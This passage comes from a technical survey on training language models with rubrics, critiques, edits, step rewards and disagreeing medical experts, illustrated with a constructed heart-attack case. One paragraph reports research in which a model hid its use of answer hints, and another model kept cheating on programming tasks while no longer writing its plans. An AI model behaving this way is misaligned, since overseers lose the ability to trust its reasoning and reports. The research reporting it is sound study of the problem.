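Lv and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with three aggregation rules. The strict gates used the same graph but removed all credit when a prerequisite failed.

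| Aggregation rule | Medicine (HealthBench) | Writing (WritingBench) | Law (PLawBench) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 56.7 | 74.1 | 68.4 |
| Strict gates | 54.6 | 72.5 | 65.0 |
| GEAR | 62.9 | 79.6 | 75.2 |

The methods ranked the same in all three fields when tested with a second model, Llama-3.1-8B. A graph with random arrows did slightly worse than the weighted sum on HealthBench, so the content of the graph matters. In a blind comparison, people preferred GEAR's answers to the weighted sum's in 73% of the pairs that were not ties. They judged how well the answers fitted the rubric, not whether the medicine or law was correct.

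Developers can get part of this benefit by writing better criteria. Lv and colleagues wrote each condition into the text of the criterion, as in "gives diet advice after telling him to call an ambulance". This recovered slightly more than half of GEAR's advantage over the weighted sum, without a new aggregation rule.

The graph can also be wrong. People checked 180 of its arrows and found 91.7% valid, but the check could not show how many arrows were missing. The method can only reduce credit when a prerequisite fails, so it can't represent alternatives, such as when a patient should take exactly one of two drugs.

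Two differences may explain why strict gates did poorly while ProRubric succeeded. The strict gates applied separate verdicts in sequence, so a mistaken "no" on one criterion could remove the credit for several others, whereas ProRubric's judge read a whole group of criteria together and gave one verdict. The studies also measured different things. Strict gates lost points on rubric scores, while grouping helped most on physician criteria that the policy had not trained on.

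### The cost of a gate

Designers can limit when a gate applies or how much of the score it affects. *RUBAS* (2026), a method for making AI agents safer, penalises breaking a strict rule in only one dimension of the score. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) sets the whole reward to zero if an answer fails any essential criterion, but partly meeting a criterion does not count as failing it. *Chaining the Evidence* (2026) gives search agents credit for their evidence only when the final answer is correct. Without that gate, some wrong answers had positive advantages, especially early in training when few answers were right.

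The strictest gates can leave the policy with nothing to learn from. If a model passes a gate 1% of the time, 92% of eight-answer groups will contain only failures, and a group with identical rewards produces no advantages. When ProRubric's researchers merged all the criteria into a single set, 63% to 66% of the sampled groups had identical rewards. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) reports a more extreme case in document retrieval, where a hit-or-miss reward left only 6.5% of groups with differing rewards. A more graded reward allowed training to continue but did not improve retrieval until it included the experts' criteria.

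Gates also magnify the effect of a judge's mistakes. Suppose an answer meets all ten criteria in a group, and the judge has an independent 95% chance of being right about each one. The answer would receive 95% of the full reward on average if the scores were summed, but it would lose the entire reward about 40% of the time under an all-or-nothing rule.

The judge can also make the opposite mistake and let a bad answer through. *MetaRubric* (2026) tested this by deleting the content that a criterion required from 1,000 answers and grading them again. GPT-4o-mini still awarded 82.0% of the credit it had given before, and GPT-5.4-mini still awarded 69.8%. If the judge gives credit for ambulance advice that is missing from the answer, a gate on that advice offers no protection. Developers therefore gain most from checking the judge's accuracy on the few criteria that act as gates.

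### A separate limit on harm

Constrained training sets a limit on harm instead of weighing harm against helpfulness. The best-known early example for language models is Safe RLHF, which Josef Dai and colleagues published in 2023. Raters judged helpfulness and harmlessness separately, and the team used these judgements to train a reward model for helpfulness and a cost model for harm. They then trained the language model to maximise its average reward while keeping its average cost below a limit.

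The algorithm turns this into a reward with an adjustable penalty:

reward = helpfulness − λ × cost

When the average cost is above the limit, λ rises and safety counts for more; when it is below, λ falls, though never below zero. The policy still trains on a weighted sum, but the developer sets an acceptable level of harm and the algorithm finds the weight. An acceptable level of harm is easier to discuss with clinicians, who may have a view on how many missed emergencies are tolerable but not on whether urgency should be weighted 0.31 or 0.35.

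A limit on average harm lets low harm to some patients offset high harm to others. An assistant could meet a 1% limit on missed emergencies while missing 10% among one-tenth of patients and none among the rest. Rectified Policy Optimization, a 2024 successor, applies the limit to each prompt instead of the average. Another 2024 successor, Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Policy Optimization, trains for helpfulness and safety one after the other, using simpler methods such as direct preference optimization. All these methods need a reliable measure of harm, and a cost model that doesn't detect delayed warnings would leave answer B within the limit.

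### Keeping several trade-offs open

Pareto methods postpone the choice of trade-off between objectives. An answer or policy is Pareto-optimal if no available alternative is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. Some methods search for a change to the policy that improves every objective at once and stop when they find none. Others produce a range of policies with different trade-offs. Lan and colleagues describe one example, Panacea (2024), which trains a single model that can adapt to different weightings after training.

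This flexibility helps if a hospital and a public health website want different balances between caution and detail. But Pareto-optimality alone is a weak safeguard. Both answers in the constructed case are Pareto-optimal, so someone still has to decide that B is unacceptable.

A Pareto method based on weighted sums also can't select the balanced way of giving bad news, even though neither extreme answer beats it on both objectives. The Chebyshev rule, which can select it, multiplies each score's shortfall from 1 by its weight and chooses the answer whose largest weighted shortfall is smallest. With equal weights, the balanced answer's largest shortfall is 0.55 and each extreme answer's is 1. In the constructed case, A's largest shortfall is 0.7, on completeness, and B's is 0.8, on urgency, so A wins narrowly.

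Rubrics are harder to fit into this framework because conventional methods assume the same objectives for every question. Lan and colleagues note that one question may have five criteria and another thirty, and that the first criterion might concern a drug dose in one rubric and a request for more information in another. Sorting the criteria into a few shared dimensions solves this problem, but it requires adding scores together within each dimension, so meeting an easy criterion can again make up for failing an important one.

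## Explanations, corrections and feedback on reasoning steps

A score measures how good an answer is but does not show how to fix it. Experts can supply that information by writing a critique of the answer, editing its text or judging the individual steps that led to it. Developers can train on this feedback in several ways, some of which do not require scoring the finished answer.

### Three responses to answer B

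In a critique, a reviewer explains in words what is wrong with an answer and how to improve it. For answer B in the constructed case, a doctor might write: "Indigestion with a tight jaw after climbing stairs could be a heart attack. Tell him to call an ambulance in the first sentence, and leave out the diet advice." Unlike the urgency score of 0.2, this critique identifies the symptoms that make delay dangerous.

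An edit makes the improvement directly. The doctor might move the warning from the last line to the first, turn it into an instruction to call an ambulance, and delete the paragraph on antacids. An edit can capture things that are hard to describe, such as how firm the wording should be. But it omits the doctor's reasons, so one can't tell from the deletion whether the antacid advice was wrong or just badly timed.

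Step feedback concerns the reasoning or actions before the answer. Suppose the assistant notes that the symptoms began on the stairs, considers both reflux and heart disease, and then settles on reflux because the man mentioned indigestion. A doctor could approve the first two steps and reject the last. A low score for the whole response would count against all three steps, because GRPO applies the same advantage to every word.

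### Training on an edit

*Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways to train on an edit. The simplest is imitation, which makes the model more likely to produce the edited text. This works well if the edited answer is good. But a busy doctor might add the ambulance advice and leave in a rambling passage about diet, and the model would learn to write both.

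Another way is to treat the edit as a preference label, with the edited text preferred to the original. The edited text then only has to be better than the original. With direct preference optimization, the penalty is

−log σ(β × (change in log-probability of the edited text − change in log-probability of the original))

Both changes are measured from the model's starting point, and β controls how strongly they count. The penalty starts at 0.69. With β set to 0.1, it falls to 0.31 once the edited text has gained 5 and the original has lost 5.

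The third way counts how many word fragments the user inserted, deleted or replaced, and trains the model to keep that count low. This reduces the edit to a single number, which is misleading about how much the edit matters, because correcting a dose from 50 mg to 5 mg counts as a tiny edit while turning paragraphs into bullet points counts as a large one. In tests with simulated users, Misra and colleagues got the best results by training several models in different ways and learning from new edits which one to use.

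In *Improving Summarization with Human Edits*, Yao (2023) trained models on both original and edited summaries, including medical ones, and got better results than with direct preference optimization.

### Training on a critique

One way to train a model on a critique is to have it revise its answer using the critique, then train it to produce the revised answer from the question alone. The revision gives the model an answer to imitate, which a critique alone doesn't provide. Jérémy Scheurer and colleagues used an early version of this method in 2023.

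Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, found that practice at revising was not enough. Ordinary reinforcement learning over two attempts improved the second attempt but often did little for the first, and users usually want a good answer straight away. Their method therefore trains the model to give the revised answer first, using

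advantage = reward of the revised answer − mean reward of the first attempts

Suppose one of four first attempts is correct, and all four are correct after revision. GRPO compares the revised answers with one another, so each gets an advantage of zero. Comparing them with the first attempts instead gives each an advantage of 0.75.

Song and colleagues also tried training the model to predict the critique itself. Both methods did better than GRPO on logic puzzles, mathematics and creative writing. On one type of puzzle, accuracy was 37% with GRPO, 80% with training on revised answers and 88% with critique prediction. The gains in mathematics were much smaller. Replacing the critique with a simple statement of whether the answer was correct generally gave worse results, so the content of the critique mattered.

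A language model with 235 billion parameters wrote the critiques for a learner with 8 billion, so the learner may have benefited from the larger model's knowledge as well as from the format. The method also needs a reward for the revised answer, which is easy to calculate for a puzzle but not for medical advice.

A reward model can also write a critique of an answer, such as "the warning comes too late", and use it to score the answer. Developers first train the model to write critiques, then train its scores on preference labels. Zachary Ankner and colleagues reported in 2024 that this method improved accuracy on a standard test of reward models by about 5 percentage points. The critique may also make the score easier to check, but the model being trained with the reward still receives only the score.

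### A model that teaches itself

Self-distillation passes more of the feedback to the policy by using the same model in two roles. As the student, the model receives only the question and writes an answer. As the teacher, it receives the question and the feedback, then calculates the probability it would have given each word of the student's answer. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

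In the version that Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026) present in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, each possible next word has its own advantage:

advantage = log(probability with the feedback / probability without it)

Suppose answer B opens with "Indigestion", to which the student assigned a probability of 0.40. Given the doctor's critique, the teacher assigns it 0.05, so its advantage is −2.08. If the probability of opening with "Call" rises from 0.02 to 0.50, the advantage of "Call" is +3.22. Words that the critique doesn't affect have advantages near zero. The critique can therefore change particular parts of the answer without the doctor marking each word.

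On programming problems, this method reached 48.8% accuracy, compared with 41.2% for GRPO. It matched GRPO's final accuracy with a quarter as many generated answers. The feedback consisted of error messages and failed tests, which are more precise than most medical opinions.

*Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation* (Rezaei, Mahmoud and colleagues, 2026) gives the teacher a rubric instead of a critique. Before training, seeing the rubric raised models' scores on medical questions by 43 to 46 points. After training, the student achieved about a fifth of that gain on new questions without seeing a rubric.

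Rezaei and colleagues compared their self-distillation method with GRPO, using the same rubrics for both. Across four models and two medical tests, self-distillation raised scores by an average of 6.1 points and GRPO by 5.9. The comparison is a fairly direct test of whether turning a rubric into one number loses something useful, and the average scores show almost no loss. GRPO did better on HealthBench for three of the four models. With a stronger judge, GRPO matched self-distillation on medical questions for one model and beat it on science questions, 39.2 to 35.9.

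The methods differed more in the content of their answers. In a check of one model's medical answers, the share of false claims rose from 30.5% to 45.1% with GRPO and to 35.1% with self-distillation. GRPO's answers also contained more claims, 38.4 on average against 25.8. A language model did the checking, so the exact rates are uncertain. For the medical questions, GRPO needed about a million calls to the judge, while self-distillation needed none.

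*Rethinking Reward Supervision* (2026) proposes a similar method that first learns a rubric for each question. Both methods rely on the teacher's ability to use the text it is given. *Learning from Language Feedback via Variational Policy Distillation* (2026) reports that a fixed teacher eventually stops helping as the student improves. Training the teacher to interpret critiques better gave stronger results on science and programming tasks.

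### What clinicians change in AI-written notes

Many clinicians already use AI software that listens to an appointment and drafts the medical note, which they correct before signing. In one pilot, *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, physicians changed a median of 9.0% of the words, with individual physicians' averages ranging from 1.9% to 69.3%. They left 14.9% of the 960 notes untouched. A physician may leave a note unedited because it is excellent or because they are in a hurry.

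Some edits contain judgement that a score would lose. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* reports that clinicians corrected apparent factual errors, added details from their specialty and made overconfident diagnoses more tentative. Other edits reflect professional habits or the layout of the records system. One clinician interviewed for *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* said a note "shouldn't read like a transcript".

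Edits can also contain facts that the model had no access to. In *Actionable Feedback*, Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026) examined 30,000 notes from an AI documentation product and estimated that more than 45% of the edited notes included at least one such addition. If a doctor examined the man with the tight jaw and added his blood pressure to the note, a model trained on that edit could learn to invent blood pressures. This is the problem of hidden context again, but here the missing fact appears in the edit, so a developer can look for it.

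Because real edits are private, Jeong and colleagues simulated them. Small models summarised 5,821 hospital stays, and GPT-5.5 edited the summaries to match the ones clinicians had written. GPT-5.5 then classified each edit in three ways:

- whether it changed the medical content;
- whether the patient's earlier notes supported it;
- whether it reflected a general standard or a personal preference.

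Jeong and colleagues trained the models on all the edits, then on versions with the unsupported edits undone. Training Qwen-2.5-7B on all the edits raised a measure of its overlap with clinicians' medical terms from 0.25 to 0.38, but lowered its accuracy rating from 3.39 to 1.94 on a scale from 1 to 5. Undoing the unsupported edits kept much of the improvement in overlap and prevented most of the drop in accuracy, even though the summaries became twice as long as the original model's.

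Nurse practitioners checked summaries of ten hospital stays. In eight cases, they found the original model's summary better supported than that of the model trained on all edits. When the model was trained on filtered edits instead, its summary was at least as well supported as the original model's in nine cases.

For one of the models, the filter agreed with clinicians in 78% of cases on whether the notes supported an edit, but in only 52% on whether an edit was personal, which the experts themselves often disagreed about. Removing the edits it labelled personal also reduced some of the gains, so some of those edits probably contained useful medical judgement. Nobody has yet shown that the filter works as well on real edits. Most of the team worked at Abridge, which makes AI documentation software.

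### Rewarding individual steps

*FaithMed* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) rewards a model on five stages of evidence-based medicine: asking a clear clinical question, acquiring relevant evidence, appraising it, applying it to the patient and assessing the conclusion. Clinicians helped design the first criteria. Software then merged, removed or rewrote them, reducing their number from 26 to 15, and a medical expert made the final edits.

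A judge grades each step only on the stages that apply to it, so it doesn't mark down a search for failing to apply evidence that the model hasn't yet found. The algorithm compares the step with others taken in similar situations:

advantage of a step = advantage from the final answer + 0.05 × advantage from the step's criteria

Each step still gets a single number, but a good search can earn more credit than the poor conclusion that follows it.

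Zhang and colleagues also tried giving the whole response one reasoning score. The table shows average accuracy on seven medical tests:

| Reward used in training | Smaller model (1.7B) | Larger model (4B) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.6% | 52.5% |
| Final answer | 41.0% | 56.5% |
| Final answer and one reasoning score | 41.5% | 56.8% |
| Final answer and a score for each step | 47.8% | 61.2% |

The reasoning criteria made almost no difference until the algorithm applied them to individual steps. This is some of the clearest evidence that a single score can waste good feedback, because it doesn't show which part of the response earned it. The advantage was smaller, at 2 to 3 points, when the models had first learned from another model's reasoning.

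In one example, a 12-year-old with leprosy had four skin patches, and the retrieved guidance reserved a three-drug treatment for patients with six or more. A model without this training chose three drugs, while the trained model applied the threshold and chose two.

When Zhang and colleagues removed the reward for one stage from the smaller model's training, the score for that stage usually fell by 8 to 9 points. The score for asking a clear question fell by only 3.2 points, probably because the model was already good at it. The judge's criteria defined both the rewards and these scores, so the drops mainly confirm that each reward improved the stage it targeted. The accuracy figures are better evidence that the reasoning became more useful.

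### Evidence gathering and expert reasoning

SIFT, a method from Li, Shung and Stadie, in *Learning What Matters*, rewards a model for finding decisive evidence while it investigates a simulated patient. Before training, a language model rates every fact in the patient's record from 0 for irrelevant to 3 for decisive. The main measure is

evidence score = total rating of the facts found / total rating of all the facts

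Suppose the record for the man with the tight jaw contains a heart tracing rated 3, a blood test rated 3, a family history rated 1 and a food diary rated 0. An assistant that finds only the heart tracing and the family history gets 4 of the 7 possible points, a score of 0.57. The reward combines this score with credit for the right diagnosis and a small penalty for each extra step. SIFT gives one reward for the whole investigation, so the model isn't told which test was the good choice.

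SIFT raised diagnostic accuracy by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points on two test sets of 75 and 81 cases, or about three to five more correct diagnoses per set. The main comparison was with untrained models, so some of the gain may come from reinforcement learning in general. But a version that rewarded finding any fact gathered more irrelevant evidence and was less accurate than SIFT.

One SIFT model diagnosed pancreatitis with 35% accuracy, the lowest of all the models tested. Doctors diagnose pancreatitis from any two of three signs, so the value of one sign depends on the others. A sum of separate ratings can't represent this, just as it couldn't for the diet and ambulance advice. The simulated patient was also unreliable. When the model ordered a blood mercury test missing from one patient's record, the simulator returned fabricated results that differed greatly from run to run.

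A simpler way to reward reasoning is to compare it with an expert's. *Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Reasoning* (Tziakouri and Menolascina, 2025) used guidelines in which expert panels explain when a scan is appropriate. A language model condensed each explanation into short statements. Each statement is scored by its similarity to the closest sentence in the reasoning of the model being trained, and the reward is the average of these scores. If two statements score 0.9 and 0.5, the reward is 0.7. If the model's recommendation is wrong, the reward is 0 regardless of the similarity scores.

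With this reward, the model's F1 score, averaged equally over the three possible recommendations, was 51.6%. The score was 52.7% when a language model judged the reasoning instead. A model that saw the same medical evidence but had no reasoning reward scored 45.6%, and one with neither scored 33.5%. About 12 points of the advertised 18-point gain therefore came from the evidence and 6 from the reasoning reward. Similarity can also be misleading, because "a scan is needed" and "a scan is not needed" share most of their words.

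### Whether stated reasons are the real ones

Experts may not know what influenced their judgements. In one experiment, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the far right, but none mentioned its position. In 1971, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein reviewed studies that compared people's stated reasons with statistical models of their judgements, and found that people tended to overstate the influence of minor cues. A doctor who preferred an answer because it looked thorough might likewise write a convincing medical justification for choosing it.

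An expert's stated reason may be useful even if it did not cause the expert's choice. Jaw tightness after exertion can be a sign of a heart attack, whatever prompted the doctor to mention it. The experiments by Song and colleagues support this view, since their critiques came from a language model rather than from someone explaining a choice. But the rewards in most of those tasks came from known correct answers, which limited the harm a bad critique could do. In medicine, researchers could check a stated reason by changing only the feature it mentions. If a doctor says that B's warning comes too late, but rates B just as low when the warning comes first, the doctor probably had another reason.

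A model's written reasoning can mislead in the same way. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic slipped hints about the answers into test questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it mentioned the hint only 25% of the time. Basing rewards on the reasoning can make it more misleading. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI penalised a model for writing about its plans to cheat on programming tasks, and after enough training it often cheated without writing about its plans.

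*FaithMed* calls reasoning "faithful" when the evidence supports it, but such reasoning may not show how the model reached its answer. Test accuracy improved, so the training changed more than the wording of the explanations. Researchers could test whether the model relies on the evidence it states by changing the threshold in the leprosy guidance and checking whether the treatment it recommends changes too. The problem is smaller for SIFT because it rewards the evidence that a model's tests uncover, and anyone can see which tests the model ordered.

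### The cost of experts' words

In the study by Jeong and colleagues, nurse practitioners took 22.5 hours to make 75 judgements about individual edits, an average of 18 minutes each, because they had to read the surrounding records. Edits made during ordinary work cost nothing extra to collect, but developers still have to pay experts to check which ones are safe to use.

Language models wrote the critiques or rubrics in several of these experiments, so the results are weaker evidence about expert judgement. Rezaei and colleagues, for example, compared different methods of training with rubrics from a software-generated dataset, so their results don't show what a doctor's own critique would add.

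## When experts disagree

A doctor's critique or rubric is a good guide for training only if other doctors would largely accept it. But two doctors often judge the same answer differently, and the developer then has to decide whose judgement the model should learn, or how to combine the two judgements.

### Four sources of disagreement

Suppose two doctors give very different scores to answer A, which tells the man with the tight jaw to call an ambulance. There are at least four possible reasons:

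- Error: one doctor was tired and misread the answer.
- Missing information: neither doctor knows the man's history, so one pictures a heavy smoker and the other a marathon runner.
- Different readings of a criterion: one thinks a "complete" answer covers every likely cause, and the other thinks it covers everything the man must do now.
- Different professional values: they agree about the risk, but not about how many unnecessary ambulance calls are acceptable for each heart attack caught early.

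Averaging experts' judgements reduces error because independent mistakes partly cancel out. Adding detail to the question helps when experts lack information, and clearer wording helps when they interpret the question differently, but none of these methods resolves disagreements that come from different values.

Even specialists make many errors. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) cites a study in which pathologists examined the same breast biopsies on two occasions. They repeated their own verdict only 53% of the time for atypia, a borderline diagnosis.

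Unclear instructions are common too. *Thomson* (2026), a technical report on training language models, cites a review of guidelines for people who evaluate language systems. In that review, 77% of the guidelines had at least one flaw, such as an ambiguous definition or an unclear rating scale. The report recommends fixing the guidelines before experts practise with them.

In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026), eight physicians judged whether each option in 50 clinical cases promoted, violated or did not affect a given value. Pairs of physicians agreed 59% of the time. Most disagreements (83%) were about whether the option affected the value at all. In the other 17%, one physician thought the option promoted the value and the other thought it violated it. Physicians may disagree more when they have to choose between values, which this task did not ask them to do.

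### Three psychiatrists and 360 replies

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) studied disagreement about mental health advice. They wrote messages on subjects from suicidal thoughts to ADHD and collected 360 replies from four language models. Three certified psychiatrists practised with the rating scales for 90 minutes, then independently scored every reply from 1 to 5 on eight factors. Afterwards, each explained their approach in an interview.

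The table gives two measures of inter-rater reliability. The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the replies. Krippendorff's alpha, the chance-corrected measure from the Forum AI study, is negative when raters disagree more than they would by chance.

| Factor | ICC | Alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | −0.203 |
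| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | −0.014 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | −0.001 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.067 |
| Empathy and validation | 0.204 | −0.024 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 0.062 |
| Actionability and encouragement | 0.274 | 0.131 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.209 |

By convention, an ICC below 0.40 is poor. However, the ICC also depends on how much the replies vary in quality. If nearly all of them were similar, even small differences between raters would produce a low ICC. That may partly explain the result here, because the psychiatrists' scores were on average only about half a point from their shared mean.

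The psychiatrists disagreed most about the most dangerous subjects. Their scores were an average of 0.60 points from the mean for replies that risked supporting suicidal thoughts or reinforcing hallucinations, and 0.57 for self-harm, compared with 0.46 for ADHD. The gap between suicide and ADHD is small but statistically significant.

The interviews revealed three approaches. Expert A put safety first and passed most replies that could not hurt anyone. Expert B cared most about engagement and worried that a safe but cold reply would make the person close the chat and never seek help. Expert C wanted replies to take account of the user's culture and be open about the limits of AI. They gave average scores of 4.19, 3.76 and 3.64, respectively.

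Experts A and C differed most over boundaries. C gave a high score only if the reply reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. Few replies did, so C gave 92% of replies a 2. A was satisfied if a reply suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy.

Jafari and colleagues consider this a conflict of values that averaging cannot settle, but a better rubric could narrow it. With separate criteria for "says it is an AI" and "suggests professional help", A and C would probably agree on which replies met each. They would still disagree about how much the reminder matters, but the developer would know what they disagreed about.

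Jafari and colleagues also report that C gave a 2 for boundaries in 96% of the cases where A gave a 4. But C gave a 2 to 92% of all replies, so A's score made almost no difference to C's. C applied a stricter standard throughout, rather than marking down the replies A liked.

### One impression behind several scores

The scores for severity and likelihood of harm were strongly correlated (0.914), even though a severe harm can be very unlikely. Jafari and colleagues conclude that the psychiatrists relied more on an overall impression of risk than on the separate factors. This looks like the halo effect, and it counts against attribute scoring.

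The evidence is weaker for the other factors. Empathy and boundary scores had a correlation of 0.90 for expert B, but only 0.40 for A and 0.05 for C. C's boundary scores hardly varied, so they could not correlate strongly with the other scores.

A sample of three psychiatrists, all trained in the United States, can show that principled disagreement exists but not how common it is. They scored each reply only once, so nobody knows how much of the disagreement was error. A 5 on the harm scales is also described as the best score in one place and as the most harm in another. Expert C gave the highest harm scores, so it is unclear whether C thought the replies were very safe or very dangerous.

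### 60,896 judgements from HealthBench

Borgohain and Mariathas studied a much larger set of judgements. To check HealthBench's automatic judge, 186 physicians had made 60,896 yes-or-no decisions about whether answers met particular criteria. Each case combined one conversation, one answer and one criterion. Two physicians judged nearly every case, and they disagreed in 22.5% of cases.

Borgohain and Mariathas attributed 2.4% of the variance in these labels to differences between physicians, 15.8% to differences between criteria, and the remaining 81.8% to everything specific to the case.

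The 2.4% covers only how lenient a physician is overall. A physician who is strict about disclaimers and generous about tone would look average on this measure. Borgohain and Mariathas attribute the 81.8% to physicians' differing reactions to particular cases and to inconsistency within each physician, but it also includes real differences between answers on which the physicians agreed. If two physicians disagree 22% of the time, the variance within cases is about 0.11. The case-level variance is 0.15, so roughly a quarter of the 81.8% is not disagreement.

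For some of the conversations, physicians had separately recorded what kind of uncertainty was present. The rate of disagreement was 28.0% where information was missing or the wording was ambiguous, 13.4% where the only uncertainty was genuine medical ambiguity, and 13.2% where there was no uncertainty. The odds of disagreement were therefore 2.55 times as high with missing information or ambiguous wording as with no uncertainty, while medical ambiguity did not raise them. Perhaps physicians who know that the evidence is uncertain can still agree that a good answer should admit it.

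These categories explain only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. The physicians' specialties made no detectable difference either, although Borgohain and Mariathas had to infer each specialty from the cases the physician graded.

### How far the studies conflict

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. HealthBench's physicians agreed in 77.5% of cases, but 77% of all their labels were "yes", so they would agree about 65% of the time by chance. That gives an alpha of a little under 0.4, compared with an overall alpha of 0.15 for the psychiatrists. Both are well below the usual minimum of 0.67.

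The studies differ more about the cause. Jafari and colleagues found stable differences between experts, while Borgohain and Mariathas found few, partly because their tasks differed. HealthBench's physicians made yes-or-no decisions on criteria that other physicians had already validated, which removed some disagreements about values before grading began. With a five-point scale for empathy, each rater has to decide what a 3 means. Strict and lenient raters can also give the same yes-or-no verdict while choosing different points on a scale.

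There are also signs of stable differences between physicians in the HealthBench data. When Borgohain and Mariathas allowed each physician to have a different standard for each criterion, these differences accounted for about half of the 15.8% share previously attributed to the criteria. That is roughly 8%, a larger share than overall leniency, and the differences resemble the dispute between experts A and C about disclaimers.

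Both studies suggest that experts disagree partly because they are missing information. Expert B said that two raters might imagine different people receiving the same reply. A developer could first add the missing details and clarify the criteria, then treat any stable disagreements that remain as likely differences in values.

### What averaging does

If expert A scores a reply 4 and expert C scores it 2, the average is 3, which neither expert chose. Averaging would be reasonable if both were estimating the same quantity with some error, but A and C are following two coherent policies, and the midpoint may be a policy that no one would defend.

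Here is an invented example of three replies to someone with suicidal thoughts:

| Reply | Safety-first expert | Engagement-centred expert | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives a crisis number and stops | 5 | 1 | 3.0 |
| Keeps the person talking | 1 | 5 | 3.0 |
| Asks one question, then gives the number and stops | 3 | 4 | 3.5 |

The third reply has the highest average score, although neither expert would choose it. It may be a sensible compromise, or it may combine the weaknesses of the other two, and there is no way to tell which from the average.

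Averaging can also remove one expert's opinion. Suppose no reply in a GRPO group reminds the user that it comes from an AI, so C gives every reply a 2 for boundaries. GRPO subtracts the group's mean, so C's scores have no effect on which replies the model learns to prefer.

Adding experts makes the average more stable. The reliability of an average of k raters is

k × ICC / (1 + (k − 1) × ICC)

The psychiatrists' overall ICC was 0.269, so the average of all three had a reliability of 0.525. An average would need 9 similar psychiatrists to reach 0.75, the conventional threshold for "excellent", or 32 for ratings of boundaries. Their average would precisely estimate the profession's mean opinion, but it could still describe a policy that no psychiatrist follows. Jafari and colleagues therefore call averaging a policy choice, not a neutral statistical step.

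### Adjudication and soft labels

In adjudication, another expert settles each dispute. When two physicians preferred different answers, Geng and colleagues asked a third senior physician to decide, and treated the result as the experts' consensus. This works well if one of the first two has misread a dose. But if they disagree because their values differ, the final label reflects the third physician's values, and the record doesn't show that they disagreed.

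Longer discussion is another option, but Jafari and colleagues worry that experts would start to conform instead of judging independently. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026) describes a compromise in which combining several physicians' ratings settled most labels without relying on a single adjudicator, and the separate ratings remained as a record of disagreement.

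A soft label records how the experts divided. If 7 out of 10 prefer answer A, the label is 0.7 instead of a win for A. With g as the reward model's score for A minus its score for B, the training penalty is

−p log σ(g) − (1 − p) log(1 − σ(g))

where p is the share of experts who prefer A. When p is 0.7, the penalty is lowest, at 0.61, for a gap of 0.85, and it rises to 0.95 for a gap of 3. If the developer recorded only the majority's choice, p would be 1, and the penalty would fall from 0.36 to 0.05 as the gap grew from 0.85 to 3. Training would then keep pushing the scores apart, as if the experts had been unanimous.

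Siththaranjan and colleagues use the same formula in their analysis of pooled comparisons, so the same Borda result applies to soft labels. Soft labels also need several experts per question, because two experts can produce only 0, 0.5 or 1. They show how large the minority was but not who was in it.

### Modelling experts separately

A developer can keep track of who disagreed by training a reward model for each expert. It takes less compute to train one shared model with a separate final layer for each expert, as an attribute model has for each attribute. The developer can then see which experts would object to an answer, and could reject any answer that one of them would consider dangerous.

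The main difficulty is that each expert provides little data. HealthBench's physicians averaged only 327 judgements each. Experts with similar approaches can share a model, and Jafari and colleagues suggest asking experts to state their clinical approach before rating. They also point to jury learning, a 2022 method from Mitchell Gordon and colleagues that predicts how individual raters would judge an item and lets the developer choose the make-up of the jury.

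Distributional preference learning, which gives each answer a range of rewards, can show that an answer is divisive. But as *Pareto-Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (2024) points out, it doesn't show whether the same raters like different answers. Suppose half the experts like an assistant's first message and half like its second. The same half may like both messages while the other half likes neither, or each half may like a different message, so that every expert likes one. The ranges for the two messages are identical in either case.

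Variational preference learning infers a rater's type from their choices and includes it in the reward model's input. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (2024) describes a test with four simulated types of rater. An ordinary reward model averaged the four types, and a distributional model detected the uncertainty but couldn't separate them. Variational preference learning recovered all four. Real schools of psychiatry overlap more than these simulated types, so they would probably be harder to separate.

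Jafari and colleagues also recommend using disagreement as a warning, so that people review contested answers or the system acts more cautiously. This requires the system to predict whether experts would disagree about a new answer. Borgohain and Mariathas tried to predict disagreement from features such as the length of the answer and the wording of the criterion. Given one disputed case and one undisputed case, their model identified the disputed one only 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Sending every conversation about suicide for review would be simpler, but it would miss disputes on other subjects.

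### Stating the values in advance

Developers can also ask people to state their values and give them to the model as a decision profile. *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (2026), a study of emergency triage, separates the probability that a patient needs emergency care from the relative cost of the two possible mistakes. If missing an emergency is R times as bad as an unnecessary referral, referring the patient is better when

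probability of an emergency > 1 / (1 + R)

Suppose two doctors agree that the man with the tight jaw has a 5% chance of a heart attack. One sets R at 50, which gives a threshold of 2%, so he should go to hospital. The other sets R at 10, which gives a threshold of 9%, so he should not. A preference label would show only that they disagreed, whereas recording the probability and R separately shows that they agree about the medicine and differ about how much worse a missed heart attack is than an unnecessary hospital visit. The researchers asked models for triage decisions without any stated priority, then with each of seven values of R described in ordinary language.

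### DARPA's In the Moment programme

DARPA, the US military's research agency, has tested decision profiles in its In the Moment programme. DARPA's *When Should Machines Decide?* (2024) describes the aim as developing algorithms that people would trust to decide independently in situations such as battlefield triage, where there may be no right answer.

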